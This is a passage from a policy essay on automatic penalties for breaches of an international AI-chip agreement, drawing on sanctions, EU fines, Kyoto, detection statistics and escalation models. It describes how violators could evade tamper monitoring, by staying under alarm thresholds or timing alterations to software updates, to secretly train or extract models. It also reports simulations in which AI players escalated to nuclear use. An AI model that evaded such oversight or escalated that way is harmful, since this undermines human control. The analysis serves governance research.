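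Presidents have had other ways to avoid an awkward determination. Highsmith describes presidents "deeming" sanctions to apply without making a formal determination, usually when the country receives little of the aid that the sanctions would end. Where a law includes a waiver, a president can acknowledge the violation without imposing the penalty. In May 1998 Clinton decided not to punish the oil companies Total (France), Gazprom (Russia) and Petronas (Malaysia) for a $2 billion gas deal with Iran, according to JTA's *Congress, Jewish Groups Concerned over Iran Policy*.

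Clinton's objection implies that a stricter penalty can lead to less honest findings. An official whose only choice is between a ruinous penalty and none has a reason to call the evidence inconclusive, but might report the violation accurately if a smaller penalty were also available.

### Did the American laws deter other states?

India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons despite the Glenn Amendment, but other states may have given up the idea of a bomb because of the same group of laws. In *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions*, the political scientist Nicholas Miller (2014) argued that many did, drawing on a statistical analysis of countries around the world from 1950 to 2000, a new dataset of American non-proliferation sanctions, and case studies of South Korea and Taiwan.

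Miller expected the threat of sanctions to work only if it was credible and the state depended on the United States. Miller thought the threat became credible in the late 1970s, when Congress passed the laws and the United States began to impose sanctions regularly. Miller measured dependence by trade, economic and military aid, and American troops stationed in the country. In Iklé's terms, the laws made a response more likely, and a state that depended more on the United States would lose more from it.

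The results fit this argument. From the late 1970s, states that depended heavily on the United States were less likely to start nuclear weapons programmes, and most of the states that did start them were isolated from it. According to Brown University's *Nicholas Miller*, nearly a dozen countries began weapons programmes between 1960 and 1980, and only a couple did so afterwards.

Sanctions look much less effective if one counts only those the United States imposed. According to reviews by Saunders, Coe and colleagues (2019) in *H-Diplo/ISSF Roundtable XI-9*, Miller's *Stopping the Bomb* (2018) found that these sanctions stopped an existing nuclear programme in 3 of 22 cases, or about 14%. The failures include South Africa, Pakistan and North Korea.

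The low figure is consistent with successful deterrence. Suppose 20 states consider building a bomb, and the threat of sanctions persuades 14 of them not to start. The other six expect sanctions but go ahead because they judge the bomb worth having anyway, and one of them gives up after sanctions are imposed. Counting only imposed sanctions gives a success rate of one in six, although sanctions or the threat of them stopped 15 of the 20 states. The 14 deterred states leave little evidence, because a government that decides against a weapons programme has no reason to announce it.

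By the same reasoning, imposed sanctions should work mainly on states that underestimated how likely or how severe they would be. South Korea and Taiwan began their programmes before the laws of the 1970s, so they had less reason to expect punishment. Both depended on American protection and stopped under American pressure. Miller also thinks that Iraq, and Iran for a time, backed down because many countries joined the sanctions, making them heavier than expected.

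Other changes in the 1970s may explain part of the trend. The Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970, and later in the decade a group of exporting countries began to restrict sales of nuclear technology. Miller found a similar pattern after accounting for treaty membership. But one of the reviewers, Matthew Fuhrmann, suspected that comparing the years before and after 1976 might still capture some of the treaty's influence. Another, Julia Macdonald, noted how hard it is to separate the effects of American sanctions from those of the export controls. Andrew Coe argued that the Soviet Union had worked with the United States to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. All three still accepted that American sanctions had made a difference.

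Even if Miller is right, it is uncertain how much of the effect came from making the sanctions automatic. Miller calls the American laws "automatic sanctions policies" in a passage quoted in The Dish's *Our War Against Nuclear War* (2014), but many of them include waivers. The United States was also showing by its actions that it would punish violators. The study compares a period of credible threats with an earlier period, without comparing automatic sanctions with equally credible discretionary ones.

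The finding suggests that penalties can work against states that depend on whoever imposes them. A major AI power depends much less on its rivals for trade and not at all for military protection. It may still depend on foreign chips, or on foreign machines to make its own, and a penalty that restricted that supply would come closest to the conditions Miller describes.

### Fines for budget deficits in the EU

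European Union members have agreed to keep yearly budget deficits below 3% of national income. The European Commission, the EU's executive, monitors the figures, and euro-area states can face fines. In November 2003 the Commission asked the EU's finance ministers to move France and Germany closer to such fines. The proposal did not win enough votes, and the ministers suspended the procedures against both countries. The EU's highest court later annulled the suspension but accepted that the ministers could not be forced to vote for the next step.

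In response to the debt crisis that began in 2009, governments made the fines more automatic. Under a regulation adopted in 2011, a euro-area state that failed to take effective action against its deficit faced a fine of 0.2% of its yearly national income. The Commission would recommend the fine, which would take effect unless a weighted majority of finance ministers rejected it within ten days. Ministers from a few large countries could therefore no longer protect one another from fines by withholding their votes.

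Spain and Portugal tested the new rule in 2016. Spain's 2015 deficit was about 5% of national income, above its target of 4.2%, and Portugal had missed its deadline for getting its deficit below 3%. On July 12 the finance ministers formally found that neither country had taken effective action. The full fines would have been about €2.2 billion for Spain and €360 million for Portugal.

The regulation also let the Commission recommend a smaller fine, or none, in exceptional economic circumstances or after a reasoned request from the country concerned. Both countries sent requests, citing their economic difficulties and reforms. On July 27 the Commission recommended fines of zero, and the ministers accepted this in August. Pierre Moscovici, the commissioner for economic affairs, argued that the public would not have understood even a symbolic fine. Britain had voted to leave the EU in June,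 and the Commission was reluctant to appear punitive.

The voting rule worked as designed, but it protected any fine the Commission recommended, including a fine of zero. The 2011 reform had moved discretion from the ministers to the Commission, which was meant to be less political. But in May 2016 the Commission's president, Jean-Claude Juncker, said that France had received leeway on its budget "because it is France".

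A year before sparing Spain, the ministers fined it €18.9 million under the same regulation for misreporting deficit figures, after the region of Valencia had left health spending out of its accounts for years. That fine was not automatic, since the ministers had to vote for it, but it was small and followed a Commission investigation into a specific fault in the records. In 2024 the EU reduced the deficit fines to at most 0.05% of national income every six months, which follows Schelling's advice to divide a large threat into smaller ones.

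### Kyoto and Canada

Under the 1997 Kyoto Protocol, most industrialised countries accepted limits on their greenhouse gas emissions for 2008 to 2012. The parties later agreed that if a country exceeded its limit, its allowance for the next period would fall by 1.3 times the excess, with the extra 30% as the punishment. The country would also have to submit a plan for returning to compliance, and could no longer sell emission permits.

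The procedure left little room to negotiate the size of the penalty. After experts reviewed its figures, each country had a 100-day cure period to buy permits from others and cover any excess. A ten-member enforcement branch then had to apply the penalty to any country still above its limit.

Canada had promised to cut its emissions to 6% below their 1990 level, but by 2009 they were about 17% above it. On December 12, 2011, the environment minister, Peter Kent, announced that Canada would leave the Kyoto Protocol. Kent said that meeting the target by buying permits would cost about C$14 billion, and complained that the protocol did not limit emissions from the United States or China. Any party could withdraw with a year's notice. Canada's withdrawal took effect on December 15, 2012, about two weeks before the commitment period ended and long before the enforcement branch could have ruled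 on its excess emissions.

The penalty was weak even for countries that stayed in the protocol. It reduced a country's future allowance, which that country would help to negotiate. A government that expected to lose 130 million tonnes could ask for a target 130 million tonnes looser, or refuse to accept another target. Japan and Russia stayed but took no limits for the second period, so a deduction from their next allowance would have had no effect. The parties also never adopted the amendment that the protocol required before penalties could be legally binding.

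The enforcement branch did carry out penalties for poor record-keeping. In April 2008 it barred Greece from emissions trading because its system for measuring emissions did not meet the protocol's standards. Greece corrected the problem and regained access in November. Several other countries, including Bulgaria and Romania, later lost and regained access in the same way. These penalties took effect at once, and a government could end them by correcting its records.

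### How governments avoided the penalties

| Penalty | Trigger | What happened | Where discretion returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| League of Nations, Article 16 | War in breach of the Covenant | No sanctions on Japan; sanctions on Italy left out oil | The finding, then the choice of measures |
| Baruch Plan | Five listed nuclear violations | The Soviet Union did not accept the plan | Before the treaty existed |
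| Glenn Amendment | Nuclear test, confirmed by the president | Sanctions in 1998, lifted in stages by 2001 | New exemptions and waivers |
| EU deficit fines | Finding of no effective action | Fines on Spain and Portugal set at zero | The Commission's power to cancel a fine |
| Kyoto Protocol | Emissions above the limit after 100 extra days | Canada left before any ruling | Withdrawal |

Governments mostly escaped automatic penalties by avoiding the finding that would trigger them, getting a waiver or withdrawing from the agreement, depending on which routes the drafters had left open. India announced its tests, which made the finding unavoidable, so relief had to come from Congress. Kyoto had no waiver for excess emissions, so Canada left. Closing one route can therefore push governments towards another, and a state that leaves an agreement also stops accepting its inspections. Italy's case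 adds a fourth route, which is to apply the penalty but omit the part that would hurt most. Governments needed none of these routes to avoid the cut to North Korea's oil promised in UN Security Council Resolution 2397, because that penalty never became automatic.

Like the sanctions Miller counted, these cases are a biased sample, because a penalty comes up for decision only after it has failed to deter someone. But a treaty whose penalty nobody has faced is not necessarily a success. Governments prefer to sign rules they already intend to follow, so its members may have had to change very little.

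The penalties for faulty records in the EU and under Kyoto were carried out with much less resistance than those for excessive deficits or emissions. They were small or easy to reverse, and auditors could check the offences. A chip agreement could penalise missing logs or late inspections in the same way. Deliberate tampering by a major power would be a more serious accusation with a heavier penalty, and the accused country would have far more reason to dispute the finding or leave the agreement.

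## How certain must detection be before a penalty follows by itself?

An automatic penalty needs better evidence than one that a government chooses to impose, because no official can stop it if the detection was a mistake. Leaders with discretion can disregard a false alarm from a faulty sensor, though they can also ignore real tampering. The evidence required depends on how often the equipment is wrong and how much harm a mistaken penalty would do.

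### Why most alarms would be false

As an invented example, suppose a country has one million governed chips and somebody alters ten of them in a year. The sensors detect 90% of altered chips, and each intact chip has a 1 in 10,000 chance of raising a false alarm during the year. That gives 9 true alarms and about 100 false ones, so only about 8% of alarms come from altered chips.

Most of the alarms in this example are false, even though the sensors are quite accurate, because almost all of the chips are intact. For 90% of alarms to be correct, engineers would have to reduce the false-alarm rate a hundredfold, to one in a million. Successful deterrence increases the share of alarms that are false, and if nobody tampers with a chip all year, every alarm is false.

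### Waiting for several alarms

One remedy is to apply the penalty only after several alarms at the same site within a quarter of a year. Suppose the country keeps its chips at 100 sites of 10,000 each. Each site would average 0.25 false alarms a quarter. If false alarms are independent, the Poisson distribution gives the chance of exactly k of them at a site in a quarter as e^(−0.25) × 0.25ᵏ ÷ k!. Multiplying the chance of enough false alarms to trigger the penalty by the 400 site-quarters in a year gives the expected number of false triggers a year. The last column shows what happens if a violator alters ten chips in one quarter, each at a different site.

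| Alarms needed at one site | False triggers a year | Chance that the ten altered chips trigger the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88 | Almost 100% |
| 2 | 11 | 89% |
| 3 | 0.86 | 22% |
| 4 | 0.05, or one in 19 years | 2% |

With a threshold of four, the rule would rarely punish an innocent country and would almost certainly catch a violator who altered all ten chips at one site in the same quarter. But a violator who knows the threshold can stay below it by spreading the alterations across sites.

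Inspectors could also count alarms across the whole country. A violator who altered one chip at every site every quarter would raise the yearly total from about 100 to about 460, while chance alone would rarely change it by more than 20 or 30. This would expose a large scheme but not a small one, which may be enough to extract a powerful AI model.

The calculation fails if many false alarms have the same cause. Suppose a bad update to the chips' low-level software makes one chip in 1,000 raise a false alarm. Each site would have about ten alarms, and about 99 of the 100 sites would reach the threshold of four. Inspectors could set aside alarms that appeared everywhere after the same update, but a violator could then time its tampering to coincide with an update.

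### What tests of real devices show

Nobody appears to have published how often tamper sensors or nuclear safeguards seals raise false alarms in ordinary use. The closest evidence comes from laboratory tests.

Tanner, Undem and colleagues tested seals for a Russian store of material from nuclear weapons (*TID Environmental Performance Testing In Support of the Mayak Fissile Material Storage Facility*, 2002). They exposed 70 seals of each main type to radiation, heat, cold and rough handling, without tampering with any. An inspector who found one broken might still have suspected tampering.

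Many of the failures shared a cause. When the testers jerked the wire loops with a falling weight, 16 metal seals came apart, and all 16 had the same kind of sleeve holding the wire. Three fibre-optic seals failed a pulling test, and technicians had assembled all three after the proper tool broke. A bad batch of parts could similarly cause several false alarms at one data centre.

Tanner and colleagues also explain that if all 70 units pass, testers can be 90% confident only that the failure rate is below 3.2%. Showing that it was below 1% would have taken 230 units, which they considered impractical. By the same arithmetic, showing that the yearly false-alarm rate was below 1 in 10,000 would take about 23,000 chips running for a year without a false alarm. Governments could collect this evidence by operating the sensors for a year or two before attaching any penalty to them.

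The sensors proposed for chips must detect a tiny intrusion while ignoring ordinary changes in their surroundings. Some enclosures contain an electrical mesh whose readings change if somebody damages it. Noise and temperature also affect the readings, according to *Information Theoretic Analysis of PUF-Based Tamper Protection* (2025). *The Wiretap Channel for Capacitive PUF-Based Security Enclosures* (2022) calls the choice between sensitivity and tolerance a "dilemma".

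*Anti-Tamper Radio* (2021) measured this trade-off for a system that sends radio signals between antennas inside a server and compares the result with an earlier reference. For ten days, a robot repeatedly lowered a one-millimetre needle through 117 holes in the part of the case that the antennas covered well, while the processor alternated between idling and full load, which shifted the readings even without a needle. The researchers set the alarm threshold high enough that no legitimate reading crossed it. At that threshold, laboratory equipment detected the needle at 114 to 116 of the holes, and cheap equipment at 90 to 108.

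The test produced no false alarms because of how the researchers chose the threshold. Even if they had fixed it beforehand, ten days without a false alarm on one server would be compatible, at 90% confidence, with a true rate as high as 84 false alarms a year.

In *Anti-Tamper Radio meets Reconfigurable Intelligent Surface for System-Level Tamper Detection*, Shaygan Tabar, Elders-Boll and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment with a thinner needle and a desktop computer, again allowing no false alarms. A sensor using a very wide band of radio frequencies detected all 250 insertions. With a narrow band, which would interfere less with other radio users, it missed 77%. A programmable reflecting surface inside the case could improve detection, although some settings made detection worse.

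Petrie and Aarne want false alarms on governed chips to be rare but do not specify an acceptable rate. They found little public information about how the most secure commercial enclosures detect tampering, probably because manufacturers rely partly on secrecy. A government asked to accept an automatic penalty would want to see test results, which manufacturers may prefer to keep secret.

### Who altered the chip, and for whom?

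Investigators have to establish that somebody altered a chip, who did it, and whether the state is responsible for that person. Suppose they are 95% sure that somebody altered the chip. If somebody did, they are 80% sure it was an employee of the site, and if it was an employee, they are 70% sure that the employee was following government orders. Each step looks fairly convincing, but the chance that the whole accusation is true is only 53%.

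Harack, Trager and colleagues suggest in *Verification for International AI Governance* that uncertainty about who attacked helps explain why cyberattacks are common and wars between states are rare. A state that invades another can expect its victim to know whom to punish, but hackers often cannot be identified reliably. Chip tampering is probably easier to attribute than a cyberattack and harder to attribute than an invasion. Few people could tamper with a chip in a guarded building, but a state that wants to hide its role may control the guards and the entry records.

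The culprit could be a thief who opened the chip to resell it. The state would then be a victim, though it might still be at fault for guarding the chip badly or failing to report the theft. A company might also alter its chips to train a forbidden model without telling its government. Under the UN International Law Commission's 2001 articles on state responsibility, a state is responsible for what its officials do, even if they exceed their instructions, and for what private people do on its instructions or under its direction or control. It is not automatically responsible for a company acting alone, but it may have broken a separate duty to supervise that company.

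The International Court of Justice faced a similar problem in the Corfu Channel case. In October 1946 two British warships struck mines in Albanian waters, and dozens of sailors died. The court could not establish who had laid the mines, but in 1949 it held Albania responsible because Albania must have known about the minefield and had not warned the ships. The judges did not accept Albania's control of the waters as sufficient proof of this knowledge. But because Britain could not investigate freely on Albanian territory, they let it rely more on indirect evidence, provided the evidence left no room for reasonable doubt.

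Treaty drafters could make responsibility easier to establish by holding each state accountable for any tampering with governed chips on its territory, whoever did it. Governments would then have a strong reason to supervise companies and guard against theft, and investigators would not need to find a secret government order to tamper with the chips. However, anyone with access to the chips could trigger a penalty against the country by tampering with them.

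A rival government or domestic opponents of the regime might set off an alarm to trigger the penalty. Requiring four alarms would not protect the target state, because a saboteur who can set off one can probably set off four. Guilty states would also blame saboteurs. One way to tell the cases apart is to look for forbidden computing, because a real violator wants to use the chips undetected, while a saboteur wants inspectors to notice the alarm. Alarms without any sign of forbidden computing would therefore point towards sabotage or a fault, unless investigators had caught a violator at an early stage.

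People may supply evidence that sensors cannot. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) consider whistleblower programmes and interviews likely to be effective for checking many claims, including those about how developers work and which chips factories produce. A witness might know who gave an order, and a fault in the chips' software would not affect the testimony. But a state could intimidate its own engineers, and a rival could pay someone to lie.

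### Punishing when nobody has cheated

Waiting for certainty would leave much tampering unpunished. The economists Edward Green and Robert Porter modeled a similar problem in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (1984), in which companies secretly agree to limit production and keep prices high. Each company sees the market price but not how much the others sell. If the price drops, a rival may have broken the agreement, or customers may have bought less.

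In the model, the companies cooperate until the price falls below a trigger level, then compete for a fixed period before cooperating again. The prospect of this price war stops them all from cheating, so weak demand causes every price war. The companies know this but punish anyway, because if they let a low price pass, each would have a reason to cheat in future.

The repeated prisoner's dilemma can illustrate the harm these mistaken punishments do. As before, both players get 2 a round if they cooperate and 0 if both cheat, and a lone cheater gets 3. Suppose the players can't see each other's moves, but both see an alarm that sounds in 90% of rounds in which one player cheats and in 5% of rounds in which both cooperate. Each round counts for 90% as much as the one before.

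Without false alarms, lasting cooperation would be worth 20 to each player. If both respond to an alarm by cheating for one round and then resume cooperation, neither gains by breaking the agreement, and cooperation is still worth about 19.1. If they respond by cheating forever, cooperation is worth only 13.8, because a false alarm will eventually end it. A much less reliable alarm that sounded in half of all honest rounds would require at least five rounds of punishment to deter cheating, and cooperation would then be worth only about 7.

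This favours short penalties that leave the agreement in force. But a mistaken penalty for chip tampering would be harder to accept than Green and Porter's price wars, in which all the companies suffer and nobody has to name a culprit. The tampering penalty falls on one state and implies that it acted in bad faith. If that state knows it is innocent, it may retaliate and prompt further retaliation.

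False alarms also make real cheating more attractive. Aarne and Petrie model an agreement between two blocs that collapses into an AI race once either detects a violation, but they do not include false alarms. In their model, the agreement is worth 1 to each bloc, and losing the race or a catastrophe is worth 0. If winning is worth 1.5 and the race has a 10% chance of ending in catastrophe, a bloc gains by cheating first only if it has more than a 74% chance of winning.

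A bloc has less to lose by breaking an agreement that might collapse by mistake anyway. If we add a 20% chance that a false alarm destroys the agreement and starts a race that either bloc is equally likely to win, complying is worth about 0.94 instead of 1, and a bloc does better by cheating if its chance of winning is above 69%.

In *Tacit Bargaining, Arms Races, and Arms Control* (1990), the political scientists George Downs and David Rocke studied imperfect information in arms races. If states cannot see each other's weapons programmes clearly, answering every apparent breach can start the race they want to avoid, so it can be better to tolerate some small or doubtful breaches.

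In *Optimal Imperfection?* (1995), Downs and Rocke gave another reason to limit penalties, which applies even when the facts are clear. Governments that sign a trade agreement cannot foresee what pressure they will face at home, so they may prefer penalties high enough to secure compliance most of the time but low enough that a government under unusual pressure can break a rule without leaving the agreement. This reasoning fits trade better than AI chips, because a government can remove an illegal tariff, but a state that has used altered chips to train a dangerous model can keep the model after it pays the penalty.

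Tolerating a few alarms also helps violators, because if they know that three alarms at a site have no consequences, they can tamper as long as they trigger no more than three. Random inspections of sites below the threshold would make this riskier without punishing anyone for a few faulty sensors.

### Examining the chips

In the opening example, laboratories would have to examine about 109 chips a year, which seems manageable. If a laboratory correctly identified 95% of altered chips and mistook 1% of intact ones for altered, it would confirm about 8.6 of the 9 true alarms and one of the 100 false ones. Its findings of tampering would be right about 90% of the time, compared with 8% for a single alarm.

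If a second laboratory had the same error rate and its errors were independent of the first's, a finding that both confirmed would be right about 99.9% of the time. Their errors would not be independent if both relied on the same mistaken description of an intact chip. Using laboratories in rival countries would reduce this risk and make a joint finding harder to reject, but either country could block the finding by telling its laboratory to disagree.

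Nuclear inspectors have long worked with such delays. According to Smartt's *Puck and Puck/SAW Loop Seals (Final Report)*, the IAEA can verify the identity of its standard metal seal only by removing it and bringing it to headquarters. In 2022 the agency announced that it had completed a new seal that inspectors can verify on the spot. Faster checks would matter even more for chips, because a violator could keep training a model during a laboratory check.

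Examiners may also need to see military or commercial secrets. Harack and colleagues would use automated checks for most of the verification and call in human assessors only if something looked wrong. The assessors would work in a neutral data centre and report only whether the evidence showed compliance. Because assessors can't be made to forget what they saw, the most sensitive cases might require them to live in isolation for years, which Harack and colleagues consider unworkable in most situations.

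Such secrecy would protect the target state but make the finding less persuasive, because other governments would receive it without the evidence. Governments reluctant to impose the penalty could say they had no way to check the finding, and officials under pressure to avoid a confrontation could more easily skew it.

### Making the owner account for its chips

The treaty could instead put part of the burden of proof on the target state. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* does this by requiring owners to switch off chips whose use nobody can verify. Inspectors would keep checking that the chips stayed off, and nobody would need to prove that the owner had broken a rule.

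Harack and colleagues explain that this burden has limits because a state can easily prove that it has something by showing it to inspectors, but can hardly prove that no secret data centre exists anywhere on its territory. Requiring a state to produce each registered chip is therefore fairer than requiring it to prove that it has never tampered with one.

A missing chip may have been lost in a fire or a shipwreck. If the treaty capped each state's total computing power, it could count missing chips as still running. An honest state would lose a little of its allowance, while a dishonest one would gain less by hiding chips. Neither would have to admit to a violation. But the lost allowance would hardly matter to a state that planned to use a few hidden chips to steal or run a powerful model.

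### Matching the penalty to the evidence

Harack and colleagues note that no agreement in history has been perfectly verifiable and leave it to governments to decide how much certainty they need. The certainty required should vary with the penalty, because a harsher penalty does more harm if the state is innocent. If M is the harm from leaving real tampering unanswered and W is the harm from penalizing an innocent state, imposing the penalty does less expected harm than not imposing it when the probability of tampering is greater than W ÷ (W + M).

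Suppose M is 20. If a needless inspection does 1 unit of harm, inspectors should visit whenever the probability of tampering is above about 5%, so a single alarm is enough. If a mistaken trade ban does 180 units of harm, the probability must exceed 90% to justify a ban. The first laboratory's finding would fall just short of that, even before accounting for doubt about who altered the chip.

A very strict standard also weakens deterrence. In the earlier example, a target state gained 3 from tampering and lost 5 if punished, so the penalty had to follow more than 60% of the time to deter it. If investigators could meet the standard of proof in only half of real cases, the state would still gain on average from tampering, even if investigators never accused an innocent state. Deterrence would then require a penalty greater than 6, but a heavier penalty would do more harm when it was mistaken,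 which would justify a still stricter standard.

Lighter penalties for weaker evidence avoid some of this difficulty but deter only small violations. The first automatic consequence may therefore be more useful if it produces better evidence. Harack and colleagues suggest this for sealed containers of chips at secret locations. If a container lost contact for longer than a set number of seconds, its owner would automatically have to bring it in for reinspection. Petrie and Aarne propose that each chip regularly signal that all is well, and that somebody investigate any chip that fails to do so.

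An innocent state loses little by accepting such an inspection, as long as the inspection does not expose military secrets. If a state refuses, the refusal itself could trigger a heavier penalty, even if the original alarm was false.

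## Could automatic penalties lock both sides into escalation?

Automatic penalties could lock both sides into escalation if the target state has also committed itself to retaliate against them. A single finding of tampering, even a mistaken one, can then start a chain of penalties and retaliation that neither government can stop without breaking its own rule.

Suppose a treaty suspends a state's operating licences once inspectors confirm tampering. That state expects to be accused eventually, so it passes a law halting exports of a vital mineral to any country that interferes with its data centres. The enforcing state already has a law that answers trade coercion with tariffs. Each government wrote its rule to deter the other, and each rule looks defensive on its own.

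Whether such a chain of retaliation dies out depends on both sides' rules together, so neither government can tell from its own rule alone. Suppose the target state answers every measure with one 80% as large, and the enforcing state answers with one 1.5 times as large. A first penalty of size 1 then leads to measures of 0.8, 1.2, 0.96 and 1.44, growing by 20% with each full exchange, even though the target state's response is always smaller than the measure it answers. If the target state answered at 60% instead, the measures would shrink by 10% with each full exchange.

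### Commitments that collide

Economists have modelled this danger in bargaining, where each side tries to commit itself to a tough demand. In Vincent Crawford's 1982 model, two sides make demands. If the demands are incompatible, each side learns privately how much it would lose by backing down, then decides whether to do so. According to the summary in *Bargaining with Uncertain Commitment* (Dutta, 2011), the two sides may fail to agree, and this risk is unavoidable when a large loss from backing down is unlikely. This is because each side has reason to make a tough demand if it expects the other to be free to give way, so both may make one. If each then has an independent 10% chance of being stuck with its demand, both will be stuck 1% of the time.

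Tore Ellingsen and Topi Miettinen reached a bleaker result in 2008. In a simplified version of their model, two sides divide a benefit worth 1, and each can try to commit itself to taking all of it. If one attempt succeeds, that side gets everything. If neither does, they split the benefit equally, and if both do, they get nothing. With a 50% chance that any attempt succeeds, one side's average payoffs are:

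| | Other side tries to commit | Other side does not try |
|---|---|---|
| Tries to commit | 0.375 | 0.75 |
| Does not try | 0.25 | 0.5 |

Each side does better by trying to commit, whatever the other does. But when both try, they end in conflict a quarter of the time, and each gets 0.375 on average instead of 0.5. More reliable commitments make this worse. If attempts succeed 90% of the time, both sides still try, conflict follows 81% of the time, and each side gets less than 0.1 on average. A side has reason to hold back only when success is certain, because it then knows that challenging a committed rival will gain it nothing. *Commitment in Alternating Offers Bargaining* (2010) notes that the result depends on both sides having to attempt their commitments before they negotiate.

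States negotiating a chip agreement could avoid locking themselves into escalation by disclosing their retaliation laws before they sign. Weaker commitments would also help. In *Bargaining with Weak Precommitments*, Tatur found that as both sides' ability to commit themselves shrinks towards zero, the outcome approaches a standard negotiated compromise.

The AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo worried that collisions could also happen because states or machines commit themselves too early. *The "Commitment Races" problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) considers agents that care only about the future consequences of their actions. Such an agent gives in to any credible threat it learns about, since resisting would only make things worse, and makes threats whenever it expects the other side to give in. Whoever commits first therefore gains an advantage. In the game of Chicken, two drivers speed towards each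 other and the one who swerves loses. A driver can win by visibly throwing out the steering wheel, but if both do this at the same moment, they crash.

In Kokotajlo's main example, two advanced AI systems each resolve to punish bullying heavily. They use slightly different formulas for a fair division, so a demand that one considers reasonable is bullying to the other. When they meet years later, they end up in all-out war. Governments could make the same mistake if one defined suspending a licence as lawful enforcement and the other as an attack on critical infrastructure.

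Kokotajlo argued that clever agents might still make such foolish commitments, because each benefits from committing before the others do, even though all would benefit from learning more first. He was not certain that the problem was serious. In April 2025, *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* proposed a solution for very advanced AI, but within days its author reported a potentially fatal flaw in the argument.

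Governments are less exposed to this race than software is, because they pass laws slowly and in public and can repeal them. A treaty could slow the race further by making new penalty or retaliation laws binding only after a waiting period, during which each state could see what the others had adopted and withdraw its own.

### What a small chance of a spiral costs

In the earlier numerical example, the enforcing state lost 1 without commitment but nothing with it, because the penalty never took effect. In practice, events such as a false finding, a company acting alone or a leader misjudging the risk will occasionally trigger the penalty.

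Suppose this happens in 5% of periods. Each time, the enforcing state loses 3 from the penalty and the ordinary retaliation, and with probability x it loses another 100 from a spiral. Its average loss per period is 0.05 × (3 + 100x), or 0.15 + 5x. This is less than 1, the loss without commitment, only if x is below 17%.

The limit depends heavily on how often the penalty takes effect:

| Periods in which the penalty takes effect | Commitment pays if the chance of a spiral is below |
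|---|---|
| 1% | 97% |
| 5% | 17% |
| 10% | 7% |
| 20% | 2% |

If both sides have committed to responding to every measure, x may be close to 100%. With the penalty taking effect in 5% of periods, the enforcing state would then lose about 5.15 per period, five times what it would have lost by ignoring the tampering.

These averages may also make commitment look safer than it is. At the 17% limit, a spiral starts in 0.85% of periods, which adds up to a 16% chance of at least one spiral over 20 periods. Few governments would accept that risk just to break even on average. Nobody can measure x in advance, and the loss of 100 from a spiral is an invented figure. If the loss were 1,000, the limit would fall from 17% to 1.7%.

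### How one mistake echoes

Strict retaliation can also prolong a conflict that neither side wanted. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a player using tit-for-tat cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move. Two such players keep cooperating as long as neither makes a mistake.

Suppose one side, A, cheats by accident. In the next round, B cheats to punish A, while A goes back to cooperating. A then cheats to punish B, while B cooperates, and they keep taking turns. With the payoffs used earlier, each side alternates between gaining 3 and losing 1, which averages 1 per round instead of 2.

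A second mistake may restore cooperation, but it is just as likely to leave both players cheating in every round, which gives them nothing. In the long run, they spend a quarter of the rounds cooperating, half taking turns cheating and a quarter both cheating. Each player's payoff averages 1 per round however rare mistakes are, because rarer mistakes also mean a longer wait for one that restores cooperation.

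Wu and Axelrod (1995), in *How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, compared ways to stop these echoes, using computer tournaments, mathematical analysis, and simulations in which successful strategies became more common. A generous version of tit-for-tat, which sometimes lets cheating pass, did very well against players that had not adapted to mistakes. Against players that had adapted, cooperation returned even faster with a contrite version, which accepts punishment after cheating by mistake and does not retaliate.

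Forgiving some cheating does little harm in this game. An echo lasts ten rounds on average if both players let 10% of cheating pass, and three rounds if they let a third pass. If each round counts 90% as much as the one before, a player can ignore up to about 63% of cheating before the other gains by cheating deliberately. The chip example allows less forgiveness, because the penalty has to follow tampering more than 60% of the time.

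Contrition is better suited to errors that the player at fault can recognise, such as the errors in carrying out a choice that Wu and Axelrod studied. A government whose own company altered chips without permission is in this position, and could accept the penalty without retaliating. But a government that inspectors have wrongly accused will see the penalty as the first offence and may feel entitled to retaliate.

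### RAND's wargame on automated systems

The research institute RAND ran a wargame on automated weapons that shows how such a misunderstanding might develop. Yuna Wong, who led the work, said in RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020) that the team wanted to know whether crises would escalate at machine speed if militaries made decisions that fast. The players represented China, the United States, Japan and South Korea in a future where China dominated the region and all four had AI and autonomous weapons.

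In December 2020, the Sasakawa Peace Foundation, a Japanese research organisation, described the moves in the wargame. After China declared that it would impose its will on the region, the United States launched a cyberattack that cut a Chinese aircraft carrier off from China's AI command system. The United States and Japan then held naval exercises with their missile defences set to work without human approval. China watched the exercises, and its AI sent a single destroyer to blockade one Japanese port. The American players could not understand the purpose of this move, and the blockade failed.

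China moved on to unrestricted submarine operations and sank an unmanned Japanese cargo ship. When the United States and Japan sent aircraft to hunt the submarines, China shot down unmanned ones. The allies then sank a crewed submarine, causing the first deaths, and China answered with a large missile attack on their fleet. The allies withdrew and China declared victory. The American side said it would have considered attacking Chinese carriers if the game had continued.

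RAND reported in its summary that the speed of autonomous systems had led to inadvertent escalation. It also found that players changed their systems' autonomy to signal resolve, which is a way of restricting one's own later choices. It judged that machines would probably be worse than people at understanding such signals, especially those meant to calm a crisis.

The game is weak evidence about automatic penalties. It was one exploratory exercise, and another group of players might have acted differently. People, rather than automated systems, also made some of the most dangerous choices, including sinking the submarine. China's attacks on unmanned ships and aircraft may be a more useful parallel. China may have considered the attacks low-risk because they killed nobody, but they still brought the allies into the fight. An enforcing state might similarly see switching off chips as mild because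 it only affects machines, and be surprised by the response.

Crisis games that the think tank CSIS ran in early 2023 had a different result. CSIS randomly varied what players knew about a rival's use of AI. Its paper *Algorithmic Stability* reports that the variation had no observable effect on the players' strategy.

AI systems might also advise governments on how to respond to a penalty, and simulations of how AI handles crises have produced conflicting results. *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) cites earlier work by Kenneth Payne in which AI players used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of simulations. In League and Dawson's own games, two AI-run nuclear powers repeatedly found ways out of a border crisis, and used nuclear weapons only after one side was explicitly told to settle the dispute on its own terms. This might suggest that fixed objectives are more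 dangerous than AI itself, but League and Dawson could not isolate the cause because they ran each version only a few times and also let players write their own moves.

### Did timetables cause the First World War?

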